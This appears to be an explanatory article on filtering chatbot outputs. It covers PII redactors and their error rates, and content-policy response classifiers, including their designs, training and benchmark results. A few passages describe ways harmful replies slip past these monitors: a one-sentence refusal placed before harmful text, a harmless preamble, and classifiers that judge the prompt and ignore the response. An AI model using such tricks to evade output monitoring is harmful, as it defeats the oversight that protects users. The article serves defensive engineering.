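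An independent evaluation, *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (2026), tested the model on 32 datasets in 14 languages without further training. The model's F1 score was 0.855 on AI4Privacy, which comes from the same publisher as PII-Masking-300k, and 0.596 on a customer-support dataset, the closest of these to the grocer's chatbot. The second score was still the best among the detectors compared, which included GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI. GPT-4o did better on medical, legal and financial text.

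### Short replies and missing clues

OpenAI also tested how much Privacy Filter relies on clues in the surrounding text. It generated about 1,200 short English examples for each of three conditions. A phrase such as "This is my home landline number" came before the personal data in the first condition and after it in the second, while the third contained only the personal data. The table shows recall for all eight categories together and for five of them separately.

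| | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 0.863 | 0.705 | 0.584 |
| E-mail addresses | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Names | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Phone numbers | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Dates | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Addresses | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |

The @ sign makes an e-mail address easy to recognize, even with little context. A phone number is only a string of digits, and Privacy Filter missed about two in three phone numbers when the surrounding words didn't indicate what they were.

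Redaction worked poorly on addresses in all three conditions, and the model card doesn't explain why. These short synthetic examples may be harder than ordinary text, so they are more useful for comparing the three conditions than for predicting how many addresses a redactor would miss in practice.

A redactor that receives only a chatbot's reply may miss personal data when the clue is in the prompt. This is an inference from the results, since OpenAI did not test pairs of prompts and replies. People often ask a chatbot for one fact and get only that fact back. If the grocer's customer asked "What's Peter Marsh's phone number?", the chatbot might reply with the number alone. The redactor would then face the no-clue condition, in which recall for phone numbers was 0.318. Its task would be easier if the chatbot wrote "His phone number is" before the digits.

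Other guidance supports the inference. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* advises customers not to submit single words or short phrases, because the same digits might be a user ID or an encryption key depending on the surrounding words. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter also warns of errors in short sequences.

One remedy is to give the redactor the prompt as well as the reply, but mask only the reply. This would probably help when the question comes immediately before the answer, but it would help less in a long conversation. In another of OpenAI's tests, a speaker said that "marigold" would mean an electricity account number, then much later gave the number, identified only by that word. Recall fell as the distance between the definition and the number grew.

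Text that arrives in pieces, as it does in streaming, causes a similar problem. Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, redact documents one piece at a time. It removed 55.2% of the sensitive information, compared with 64.1% when it had the whole document. They say this is because some of the clues came later in the text.

A redactor can also miss personal data because the data never reaches it. Amazon's filter, for example, doesn't inspect the instructions that a model sends to other software. According to AWS, if a chatbot sends a program an instruction to write a customer's e-mail address to a file, the filter won't mask the address.

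### How do the detectors compare?

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on the same 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. The records included e-mails, chat transcripts and log entries, and contained 51 types of personal information. The detectors were Presidio, Privacy Filter, two general-purpose language models and GLiNER, an open model that can search for types of entity it was not specifically trained on.

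| Detector | F1, any overlap | F1, exact span |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.145 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.293 |
| Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.171 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.558 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.602 |

Presidio caught everything in the résumé test but did very poorly on REDACT, which is quite a different test. The résumés were in English, followed one layout and contained a few familiar types of personal data, and the team had added patterns for the types Presidio lacked. REDACT covers many more languages and types, including some for which Presidio has no recogniser.

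REDACT's counting rules also lower the scores. It lists a full name as three items (the whole name, the given name and the surname), so a tool that correctly masks "Peter Marsh" as one span is still counted as missing two. It also counts placeholders such as "[NAME]" as items to detect, although a placeholder in a chatbot's reply exposes nobody and OpenAI trained Privacy Filter to ignore them. The ranking of the detectors is therefore more informative than their scores.

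Privacy Filter's score fell from 0.512 to 0.171 when its spans had to match REDACT's exactly. It often found the right part of the text but began or ended the span in a different place. The scores don't show whether its spans were too short, which would leave part of an address visible, or too long, which would hide a few harmless words.

Vats and colleagues also grouped the personal data by sensitivity. Their highest tier includes religion, health, sexual orientation, political party, criminal history and dates of birth. Presidio's recall was 0.07 in this tier and 0.23 in the lowest, which includes cities and job titles. The general-purpose models did best on the most sensitive data, with recall of 0.74 for GPT-4.1 and 0.77 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Privacy Filter, which has no category for religion, reached 0.57, but largely through its broad labels for account and identity numbers.

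This difference arises because a redactor that searches for names and numbers will miss a sentence like "She stopped eating pork when she converted," while a language model can use its meaning. Still, Vats and colleagues caution that synthetic text may state such facts more plainly than people do. The two human annotators who checked a sample of the records also disagreed more about sensitivity than about any other label.

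The general-purpose models cost more to run, which is the main reason the team used only 1,000 of its 13,427 records. An operator that sends each response to an outside company's model also gives that company the data the operator is trying to protect. Privacy Filter is less accurate on this benchmark but can run on the operator's own computers.

### Over-redaction

A redactor also sometimes masks text that it should leave alone. A pattern that matches phone numbers would mask a helpline's number as well as Mr Marsh's. If the grocer's chatbot gave a helpline number to the customer who had stopped eating, the redactor could remove the most important part of the reply.

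Privacy Filter is meant to avoid such errors by distinguishing private people's details from public ones, but OpenAI's own demonstration shows how difficult this is. The announcement shows an invented work e-mail before and after masking. The filter correctly hides the names and contact details, but it also hides a product's launch date and a project file's reference number. Neither identifies a private person, so by the model card's definitions both should probably have stayed.

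Operators can reduce over-redaction by raising the confidence threshold or by switching off recognisers they don't need. Switching off unneeded recognisers is often better, because raising the threshold usually means missing more real personal data. For example, a grocer that never handles driving licences has no need to search for nine-digit licence numbers, and doing so redacts some of its order numbers by mistake.

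Fine-tuning can also change what a redactor leaves in. OpenAI has trained an internal version of Privacy Filter to separate private addresses from public ones, such as a politician's official residence. Training on the text alone won't settle every case, because whether it is right to reveal an address can depend on who is asking and why, a question that the theory of contextual integrity addresses.

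### Weaker languages and unusual formats

Redactors protect some people better than others. OpenAI warns that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names, names that follow regional conventions, and names with many honorifics. Someone whose name was rare in the training data is therefore more likely to have it exposed.

Privacy Filter also works less well in many languages other than English. OpenAI took the test in which the clue comes before the personal data and repeated it in eleven other languages. Recall was 0.956 in English but 0.719 in Arabic, 0.718 in Indonesian and 0.715 in Turkish. In Korean it was 0.821, but about a third of the flags were wrong. The gap between English and the other languages may be smaller than it looks, because elsewhere the model card reports an English recall of only 0.863 for what appears to be the same set of 1,181 examples, and OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy.

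In another synthetic test, recall ranged from 0.801 in Hausa to 0.931 in Portuguese, so a multilingual chatbot needs a separate test in each language it uses. This test did not isolate the effect of the clue's position.

Unusual formatting also causes errors. Privacy Filter's recall was 0.674 when OpenAI wrote digits as words, as in "two six eight", and 0.631 when it put extra spaces inside the personal data. Line breaks mainly lowered precision, because Privacy Filter sometimes labeled pieces of a broken web address as people's names. A chatbot can produce any of these formats by accident or because a user asks for it.

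### The chance of catching everything

A high recall for each item can still leave many responses with a leak. Suppose that a response contains ten items of personal data and a redactor has a 0.98 chance of catching each one. If the redactor's errors are independent, meaning that missing one item makes it no more or less likely to miss another, the chance of catching all ten is:

0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.817

At least one item would stay visible in about 18.3% of such responses. To reduce the share to 2%, the redactor would need a recall of about 0.998 for each item.

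The independence assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. If a response listed ten phone numbers in the same unfamiliar format, the redactor might miss all of them for the same reason. For the same average recall, clustered errors leave more responses fully redacted but expose more people in each response that leaks data. In the extreme case, the redactor would catch all ten items in 98% of responses and none in the other 2%.

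A recall of 0.98 is also optimistic for many products. It is close to Privacy Filter's recall on PII-Masking-300k, which OpenAI measured by token rather than by item. If recall were 0.863, the overall figure from the test with the clue first, the chance of catching all of ten independent items would be about 23%.

### Why redacted text is not anonymous

Even if a redactor masks every name, number and address, someone may still be able to work out who the text is about. The masked version of one of the synthetic résumés still describes a forklift operator who has worked at Northwind Logistics in Memphis since 2021. Yashwant and colleagues deliberately kept the city and employer because they are useful and don't identify anyone on their own. Combined with the job and starting year, though, they might fit only one person.

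A chatbot's reply can also identify someone whose name has been redacted. If the grocer's chatbot said that the order had gone to {NAME}, the dentist across the road, the customer would know who it meant.

Jeon and colleagues measured how much information remains after redaction. Their benchmark contains 514 e-mails and student essays, with policies that define what is sensitive. Human reviewers and a language model broke each text into the separate facts that a reader could find or infer. After redaction, another model judged which of those facts a reader could still infer.

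The benchmark compares masking with rewriting, in which a language model rephrases the text to leave out what the policy forbids. Across eleven models, masking removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts. Rewriting removed more, but also removed much of the harmless content. Two rounds of rewriting by GPT-5-mini removed the largest share of sensitive facts, 80.9%, but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones, which might make a chatbot's reply useless.

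Rewriting can also introduce errors. In the texts that GPT-4.1 rewrote, 3.36% of the statements had no support in the original. These results apply to confidential information in general, including business plans, so they don't measure how well redactors hide a person's identity. They do show that a text often still reveals a fact after the words that state it most directly are removed.

Language models have made it easier to put such facts together. *AgentDoxx* (2026), a study of re-identification, reports that in earlier work a system based on language models identified 9 of 33 scientists from anonymised interviews. The sample is too small to give a general rate, and scientists may be unusually easy to find because they publish their work. But the result suggests that removing names is not enough to make a text safe to release. *AgentDoxx* also cites Ko and colleagues (2026), who found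 that a model may infer someone's identity during an ordinary analytical task without being asked to.

A masked reply to a single customer carries less risk than a published dataset, because fewer people will see it and most have no reason to investigate. The risk grows if the operator keeps thousands of masked conversations and later shares them. OpenAI states in its model card that Privacy Filter aids redaction but does not guarantee anonymity.

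## How does a classifier decide whether a response violates a content policy?

A response classifier takes the user's prompt and the model's response and predicts whether the response violates a policy. Some classifiers also receive the policy as text every time they run. Others learn a policy during training, so the operator supplies only the prompt and the response.

The classifier's verdict may be a single word, such as "unsafe", or a score between 0 and 1 that the operator compares with a threshold. Many classifiers also name a category, which lets the operator treat encouragement of self-harm differently from a recommendation of a rival shop. *AdaGuard* (2026) presents a classifier that lists which of the operator's own rules a text broke. Other software must be able to read this list, so the evaluation rejected answers that named the right rules in the wrong order.

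Some classifiers write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so a reviewer can check that reasoning. But the verdict can contradict it. *ConsisGuard* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes classifiers that identify a response as harmful in their reasoning and then label it safe, and others that do the reverse. An operator who keeps the reasoning as an audit record therefore can't assume that it explains the verdict.

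### One prompt, three replies

Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot how to burn down his shop without his insurer finding out. The chatbot might reply in any of these ways.

| Reply | Content | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines and suggests that he speak to a debt adviser. | Acceptable |
| Safe explanation | The chatbot says that insurers send investigators, who study burn patterns and test the debris for fuel. | Acceptable |
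| Compliance | The chatbot gives him steps for starting the fire and disguising its cause. | Violation |

The same prompt can receive both harmless and harmful replies, so a classifier that labelled replies by their prompt would get some wrong. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) therefore labels the training examples for its response classifier by the response alone. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks a harmless question about how toxic a pesticide is, and several paragraphs later the answer turns into instructions for making a poison.

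Topic words don't determine the label either. The safe explanation mentions fire, fuel and insurers, perhaps more often than the compliant reply does. The compliant reply is a violation because the shopkeeper could act on it. Lenin and colleagues found that a classifier can also flag "coke" when it means the drink, which would cause frequent false alarms for an online grocer.

A response can open with an apology and still violate the policy. "I can't help with that, but here is how it is generally done" introduces a violation if a usable procedure follows. Users could evade an earlier HaloGuard model by getting a one-sentence refusal placed before the harmful text. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier with a separate label for refusals and a rule that marks any detected refusal as safe. That rule could let a mixed reply through if the classifier mistook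 it for a refusal. The paper's benchmark results use a different rule, which combines the safety label with the harm categories.

The classifier needs the prompt to interpret the response, but it should not treat an alarming prompt as evidence that the response is harmful.

### Fixed categories

The main designs differ in where they keep the policy, which determines how an operator can change it.

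| Design | Where the policy is | How to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories | In the trained model | Label new examples and retrain |
| Policy supplied at run time | In the text that the classifier reads | Edit the text |
| Scoring head on a small model | Mostly in the trained model | Usually label new examples and retrain |
| Written constitution | In a document that guides the creation of training examples | Edit the document, generate new examples and retrain |

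Meta's Llama Guard popularised the first design in 2023. It was a language model trained to compare a prompt or a response with a list of risks and write a verdict. Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard are more recent models of this kind.

A classifier trained on a fixed set of categories doesn't require the operator to write a policy, and training on many examples of those categories can make it accurate. OpenAI, which offers a classifier that reads the policy at run time, concedes that a traditional classifier trained on thousands of examples will probably do better at its particular task.

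The drawback is that the categories become outdated. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "alignment lag" for the delay between a new safety requirement and a retrained model that meets it. Running the classifier can also take a lot of computation. Zaratiana and colleagues compared their classifier with six language-model classifiers of 7 to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), all of which generate verdicts token by token.

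Operators can sometimes replace a classifier's built-in list of categories. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) used a software setting to give Llama Guard 4 a policy for the social network Bluesky. However, a classifier may accept a new policy as text without adopting its categories. In the tests for *AdaGuard*, Qwen3Guard received the operator's policy but kept using its own fixed list.

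### A policy supplied at run time

In 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a classifier that anyone can download and use with their own policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the safety organisation ROOST, explains that the policy goes in the system message and the text to classify in the user message. The model reasons through the policy before classifying the text. An operator can run a draft policy over existing conversations to find definitions that are too broad, then correct the wording without retraining the model.

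This flexibility requires time and computing power. The larger version has 117 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active at once, and fits on a single H100, a data-centre graphics processor, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*. A version with 21 billion parameters responds faster. Both generate reasoning before each verdict, and the operator can set the amount of reasoning to low, medium or high. OpenAI first uses small classifiers with high recall to find potentially relevant content, then runs its reasoning classifier only on that content.

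Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, avoid the long reasoning by turning each rule into a yes-or-no question, such as "Does this content promote violence?" Their model has 3 billion parameters. It reads an instruction that says how strict to be, then the question, then the text. The software compares the model's raw scores for the next token being "yes" or "no", z_yes and z_no:

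s = e^(z_yes) ÷ (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

If z_yes is 2 and z_no is 0.5, s is 7.39 ÷ (7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. The default threshold is 0.5, so the classifier reports a violation.

To follow rules it has never seen, the model has to learn to use the question as well as the text. Calvi and colleagues therefore had a language model rewrite harmless passages so that each violated one category but not a closely related one. They paired each rewritten passage with two questions, the first to be answered "yes" and the second "no". A model that only detected unpleasant text would get the second question wrong. Adding about 4.4 million examples made this way raised F1 from 61.1% to 84.4% on a separately designed list of categories.

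On a similar test of unfamiliar categories, gpt-oss-safeguard still scored slightly higher than the finished Shieldstral model (an F1 of 94.1% against 91.3%), but it is much larger and had to generate its reasoning first. Shieldstral saves less computation when a policy has many rules. The Bluesky test used ten harm labels, so the researchers ran the model ten times on every post. gpt-oss-safeguard can take several policies at once, although OpenAI found that each added policy slightly reduced accuracy.

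CourtGuard, a system by Suleymanov and colleagues, uses more computation to examine the policy more thoroughly. It first retrieves the relevant passages from the policy documents. One language model then writes arguments that the response is dangerous and another writes a defense, normally for two rounds. A third model judges the response, scoring it from 1 to 3 for breaches of the rules and again from 1 to 3 for practical danger. A total of 3 or less means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe. Operators can change the policy by replacing the documents, but each verdict takes five model calls, which is a lot for a chatbot's ordinary replies.

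### Turning "no medical advice" into a policy

A classifier that reads the operator's policy can apply it only as precisely as it is written. Even experienced teams often struggle to turn broad safety goals into precise rules, according to OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). Imprecise rules can leave gaps in protection or make filters block too much.

Suppose the grocer tells its chatbot to give "no medical advice". A classifier given only that rule can't tell whether the chatbot may read out the dose on a packet of vitamins or advise a customer with a swollen throat to call an ambulance. OpenAI's guide recommends a policy with an instruction, definitions, criteria for what is and isn't a violation, and four to six short examples of borderline cases. The grocer could write the following policy.

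| Part | Text of the policy |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Read the customer's message for context, but label only the chatbot's reply. Return 1 for a violation, 0 for an acceptable reply or R for human review. |
| Definition | Medical advice is a diagnosis, or a recommendation about medicine, supplements or diet for a particular person's health. |
| Violation | The reply suggests a cause for a person's symptoms. It tells a person to start, stop or change a medicine or supplement. It says that a product is safe for a person's medical condition. |
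| Acceptable | The reply repeats a product's label, including its ingredients, allergens and directions. It gives general facts about nutrition. It tells a person to see a doctor, ask a pharmacist or call emergency services. |
| Priority | If a reply contains both acceptable text and a violation, return 1. A disclaimer does not change the label. |
| Review | If the label depends on an earlier message that is missing, return R. |

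The borderline examples show the classifier how to apply these definitions.

| Reply | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| To a customer with coeliac disease: "The packet says these biscuits are gluten-free." | 0 | It repeats the label. |
| To the same customer: "These biscuits are safe for you." | 1 | It judges a product against her condition. |
| "The directions say one tablet a day." | 0 | It repeats the label. |
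| "You sound short of iron, so take two a day." | 1 | It makes a diagnosis and changes the dose. |
| "I'm not a doctor, but you could skip tonight's tablet." | 1 | The disclaimer makes no difference. |
| "If your throat is swelling, call 999 now." | 0 | It sends the customer to emergency services. |

The two replies about biscuits are hard to separate, and another grocer might reasonably allow both. The operator has to make that choice, because the classifier can't infer it from the words "medical advice". The disclaimer rule is also a choice, and it is stricter than the MLCommons category for professional advice, under which a disclaimer might excuse the reply about skipping a tablet.

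OpenAI advises operators to leave out words such as "generally" and "usually", to say which rule takes precedence when two conflict, and to send ambiguous cases to a person. The model can handle policies of about 10,000 tokens, but early tests suggested that 400 to 600 tokens work best. The grocer's policy and examples total roughly 400 tokens.

A rule written for one deployment would need different wording in another. Suleymanov and colleagues give the example of a healthcare company that wants its chatbot to explain general wellness but not to diagnose or prescribe. A fixed classifier trained to reject medical answers might block the wellness explanations. A classifier that takes a written policy as input needs only new definitions and examples to adapt.

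Operators don't have to write a policy from scratch. In March 2026 OpenAI published ready-made policies for products that teenagers use, including one on harmful body ideals, which is relevant to the grocer's reply about not eating. The guide's sample policy on dangerous activities includes two borderline examples. A question about where to buy an allergy medicine is acceptable, but the same question from someone who wants it for a dangerous online challenge is not.

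### Scoring heads on small models

Some classifiers have a scoring head, a small final layer that converts the model's internal numbers into a score for each label. This is faster than generating words to choose between a few labels.

GLiGuard uses this design and has only 0.3 billion parameters. It reads the label names and descriptions together with the text, then scores all the labels, including 14 categories of harm, in one pass. Zaratiana and colleagues report that it processed up to 16 times as much text per second as the larger classifiers and returned results up to 17 times faster. Operators can choose which supported tasks and labels to include without retraining the model, but this is less flexible than writing a new policy.

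HaloGuard 2.0, a classifier from Astroware AI with 0.8 billion parameters, estimates the probability that a response is unsafe and updates it after every token. Before scoring the response, it processes a paragraph defining safe and unsafe responses, a list of 27 categories and the user's prompt. An earlier classifier for prompts, presented in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), generates a label that names the policy. HaloGuard 2.0 gives only a probability because generating a label after every token would multiply the computation required. An operator would need another way to find out which rule a response broke.

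Scoring takes little compute. On one H100, HaloGuard 2.0 took 0.37 milliseconds per token for each response when it checked 64 responses at once. Training the English version took less than six hours on two H100s. Changing the policy would still take substantial work, because the training used 584,575 labelled responses and someone would have to relabel or replace the affected ones.

### Training examples from a constitution

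One way to produce so many training examples is to write down principles for what the model may and may not say, then have language models generate examples from them. Anthropic calls these written principles a "constitution" and used this method for its Constitutional Classifiers, which protect its Claude models against attempts to obtain dangerous information, such as how to make chemical or biological weapons. The finished classifier scores a response token by token as Claude generates it.

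The constitution has to describe acceptable content too. Otherwise the classifier would train only on harmful text about a subject and learn to flag all text about it. HaloGuard's constitution, for instance, has 29 policies on harmful content and 17 on harmless content, divided into 2,940 subcategories. The training data also includes harmless text on the subjects covered by the harmful-content policies, such as historical or medical explanations.

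Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that an early prototype refused too many requests and needed too much computing power. An updated version refused 0.38% more often and used 23% more computing power than Claude without the classifiers.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage successor that uses less computation. A small classifier screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier, which evaluates the response together with the conversation. The previous system examined outputs in isolation and was easier to evade. Anthropic says the new system adds only about 1% to the computation required.

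Much of the saving comes from a linear probe, which reads the numbers that Claude has already computed while generating its response. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, this takes about 377,000 operations per token:

2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832

Running a probe takes thousands of times less computation than running even a small separate classifier. But a probe needs access to the model's internal numbers, so an operator who rents a model over the internet usually can't add one.

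Privacy Filter is less flexible than many of these classifiers. Its categories are part of its scoring layer, so an operator can't add a category for religion without retraining the model. With gpt-oss-safeguard, the operator could write a rule about religion and apply it to the next response.

### A classifier that judged the prompt

A classifier that receives both the prompt and the response may still rely mostly on the prompt. Lenin and colleagues found this problem in the first version of HaloGuard 2.0. Its training data contained 478,532 responses, including 144,721 violations, and 97.8% of the violations were harmful from the first token. With such data, a classifier can score well in training by judging the prompt and largely ignoring the response.

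The team tested for this with 332 matched pairs. Each pair had one prompt and two replies, one that became harmful partway through and one that stayed safe. The classifier got a pair right only if it flagged the harmful reply and did not flag the safe one.

| Replies flagged | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the harmful reply (correct) | 46 | 13.9% |
| Both | 152 | 45.8% |
| Neither | 134 | 40.4% |
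| Only the safe reply | 0 | 0% |

Tossing a coin for each reply would get 25% of the pairs right. The classifier did worse because it nearly always gave both replies the same verdict.

The zero in the last row is weak evidence that the classifier was ignoring the responses. Lenin and colleagues also argue that a classifier that read them would sometimes get a pair backwards, but a perfect classifier never would. The timing of the flags is better evidence, because in the harmful replies the typical first flag came 40 tokens before the harmful text began, when there was nothing in the response to object to. On the public benchmarks, a later test version made 37.4% of its false alarms within the first three tokens.

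The test was hard for this classifier because all the harmful replies began safely, and very few of its training examples did. Even so, the result revealed a fault that might not have shown up in an ordinary test. If most harmful prompts in a test receive harmful replies, a classifier can score well just by recognising the prompts.

### Matched pairs and an averaged model

To reduce false positives, the team gave the classifier more examples of safe replies on sensitive subjects by relabelling 19,033 borderline responses as safe, without adding harmful replies to match. The false positive rate halved, but recall fell by 17 points because the classifier had begun to label whole topics as safe. The equivalent in the shopkeeper's case would be training it on many explanations of how investigators detect arson and no instructions for committing it.

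The successful correction used matched pairs. Lenin and colleagues studied the first version's mistakes and generated 106,043 new responses, about half of them harmful. They paired each safe reply with a harmful one that answered the same prompt in similar words and at a similar length, but gave the user real help in causing harm. The classifier could therefore no longer infer the label from the prompt. About half of the harmful replies also opened with safe text, so the classifier could not rely on the opening alone.

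The same language model had to write both the safe and the harmful reply in each pair. In an earlier attempt, different models wrote the two replies, and the share of test pairs that the classifier got right rose from 13.9% to 88%. Its average F1 on six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues attribute part of the gap between these gains to writing style, which the classifier could use to tell the models apart without judging the content.

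The team then trained a copy of the first version on the matched pairs alone. The copy corrected many of the original mistakes, but its scores for safe and harmful responses moved closer together, so no single threshold separated them well. In an early round, its average F1 was 69.1, below the first version's 72.8. A model retrained from scratch on both the old and new examples scored 70.7.

Averaging the two models worked better. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its output, and the team took the midpoint between each weight in the first version and the same weight in the corrected copy:

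θ_released = ½ θ_base + ½ θ_corrective

A weight of 0.2 in the first version and 0.6 in the copy would become 0.4. The method can work because the copy started from the first version's weights, so the two models remain closely related. The released classifier kept much of the correction and regained a usable range of scores. Its average F1 was 83.6, and it made 38% fewer false alarms than the first version.

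The improvement may be smaller on new data, because the team used errors on the same six benchmarks to decide which kinds of examples to generate. It did check that no benchmark responses entered the training set. The team did not report a matched-pair score for the released model, so the higher F1 is only indirect evidence that the classifier now uses the response in its decision.

Averaging also undid part of the correction. In an earlier round, the equal average caught 47.6% of the harm that began partway through a response, while the corrected copy alone caught 72.6%. But the copy's average F1 on the benchmarks was lower, at 76.3 compared with 81.0. Lenin and colleagues suggest that operators who most need to catch harm early might prefer an average that gives the corrected copy more weight.

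## How often do response classifiers err?

Lenin and colleagues report that HaloGuard 2.0 missed 19.5% of violations and wrongly flagged 14.3% of acceptable responses across six public benchmarks. Those rates don't apply to other products, because a classifier's errors depend on the responses it checks, the language they are in and whose labels count as correct.

### A test on 41,944 responses

Prompt and response labels agreed in 50.46% of the 41,944 pairs from seven open models that Mishra and colleagues studied. To measure how far this agreement exceeded chance, they used Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two sets of labels agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than unrelated labels would.

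About 53% of the prompts had a malicious label, and 3.66% of the responses were harmful. Even if the two sets of labels were unrelated, they would agree on about 47% of the pairs:

(0.53 × 0.0366) + (0.47 × 0.9634) ≈ 0.472

Kappa is the agreement above that level, divided by the most there could be:

(0.5046 − 0.472) ÷ (1 − 0.472) ≈ 0.06

The low kappa of 0.06 probably understates how closely harmful requests match harmful responses, because 2,658 of the 3,178 prompts labeled malicious were marked as prompt injections, which may be harmless. Only the other 520 were clearly harmful instructions.

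The team then tested five classifiers on 6,998 responses that it had kept out of training. The table shows the two generative classifiers before and after further training on the study's data. These two also gained the most from reading the response.

| Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.174 | 0.446 | 0.250 |
| Llama Guard 3, after training | 0.749 | 0.876 | 0.807 |
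| WildGuard, as released | 0.501 | 0.735 | 0.596 |
| WildGuard, after training | 0.576 | 0.759 | 0.655 |

The best F1 in the study was 0.807, which corresponds to missing about 31 of the 249 harmful responses and wrongly flagging about 73 acceptable ones.

Much of the improvement probably came from learning the study's definition of harm, which counts a response as harmful only if it complies with a malicious intent. The released classifiers had learned other definitions. The test also favoured the trained versions, because the same seven models produced their training and test responses and the same language model labelled both. An operator who installs a ready-made classifier can't assume it will do as well as the trained versions did.

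### How much of a response does a classifier need?

Mishra and colleagues also gave the trained classifiers only the beginning of each response. They measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision at every level of recall, so it doesn't depend on one threshold. With the first 30% of a response, the classifiers reached about 85% to 95% of their AUPRC on the whole response. Llama Guard 3 scored about 0.05 with the prompt alone, 0.78 with 30% of the response and 0.885 with the whole response.

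It would still be unsafe for a classifier to stop reading after the first third, because it would miss a reply that turned harmful near the end. Mishra and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit this with a harmless preamble. They tested the classifiers on shortened versions of finished responses and didn't run a monitor that stops a response midway, so they don't report how many acceptable responses such a monitor would interrupt or how much harmful text users would see first.

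### Scores on public benchmarks

Lenin and colleagues compared HaloGuard 2.0 with other open classifiers on six benchmarks with 12,347 labelled responses. The table gives F1 as a percentage for some of the models. SafeRLHF consists of questions and answers with human safety labels. XSTest contains responses to harmless prompts that sound dangerous, and WildGuardTest mixes adversarial conversations with ordinary ones.

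| Classifier | Parameters | SafeRLHF | XSTest | WildGuardTest | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 billion | 81.7 | 85.4 | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 70.5 | 92.1 | 78.9 | 83.6 |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 62.0 | 93.5 | 80.4 | 82.5 |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 64.2 | 94.7 | 75.4 | 81.4 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 4 billion | 67.6 | 88.5 | 76.4 | 81.0 |
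| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 billion | 63.8 | 93.8 | 80.7 | 80.9 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 42.5 | 88.9 | 66.4 | 68.9 |

Astroware AI, HaloGuard's developer, compiled this comparison. It took the scores for gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral from a paper by Shieldstral's developers, and the other rivals' scores from the Qwen3Guard report.

Lenin and colleagues also chose HaloGuard's two thresholds on the benchmarks themselves. To estimate how much this helped, they chose the thresholds on half of each benchmark and tested them on the other half. The average fell to 83.3, slightly below Qwen3Guard-Gen's. This test still doesn't correct for the training examples the team had generated from HaloGuard's errors on the same benchmarks.

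The ranking also depends heavily on SafeRLHF, where HaloGuard scored 11 points higher than any other model. Without that benchmark, Shieldstral would have the highest average, at 86.6, and HaloGuard would average 84.0. But HaloGuard is the smallest model in the table, and it has to classify a response as the text arrives, while most of the others read the finished response.

F1 also doesn't show whether a classifier's errors are mostly false alarms or missed violations. With the same thresholds, HaloGuard wrongly flagged 27.0% of the acceptable responses in the Aegis 2.0 benchmark and missed 7.9% of the violations. On WildGuardTest, it wrongly flagged 4.9% and missed 30.1%.

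### Why most flags can be false alarms

Suppose a chatbot writes 100,000 responses and 1% of them violate the content policy. A classifier with HaloGuard's error rates on WildGuardTest would produce these results.

| | Violation | Acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 699 | 4,851 | 5,550 |
| Not flagged | 301 | 94,149 | 94,450 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The precision is:

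699 ÷ 5,550 ≈ 0.126

About 13% of the flags would be correct, and 301 violations would still reach users. If the operator blocked every flagged response, it would withhold about seven acceptable responses for each violation it stopped.

On WildGuardTest itself, the same error rates give a precision of about 74%, because 16.7% of its responses are violations. The next table keeps the error rates fixed and varies the share of violations.

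| Share of responses that are violations | Violations caught per 100,000 | False alarms per 100,000 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.7% (WildGuardTest) | 11,673 | 4,082 | 74% |
| 3.66% (the corpus of Mishra and colleagues) | 2,558 | 4,721 | 35% |
| 1% | 699 | 4,851 | 13% |
| 0.1% | 70 | 4,895 | 1.4% |

An online grocer's chatbot would probably be near the bottom of this table, since most of its replies concern deliveries and refunds. The classifier's false positive rate might also be lower than 4.9% on these replies, because a reply about a late order is easier to judge than many of the responses in WildGuardTest. The rate would have to fall to about 0.7%, with recall unchanged, for half of the flags to be correct when 1% of responses are violations. The grocer can find the actual rate only by testing the classifier on its chatbot's replies.

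### Disputed labels

All these error rates are accurate only if the benchmark's labels are right. Lenin and colleagues checked the labels by reviewing 3,107 benchmark errors from an intermediate version of HaloGuard.

| Cause of the apparent error | Share of the 3,107 errors |
|---|---|
| The classifier was wrong | 66.6% |
| The benchmark's label was wrong | 19.4% |
| The benchmark and HaloGuard followed different policies | 18.1% |

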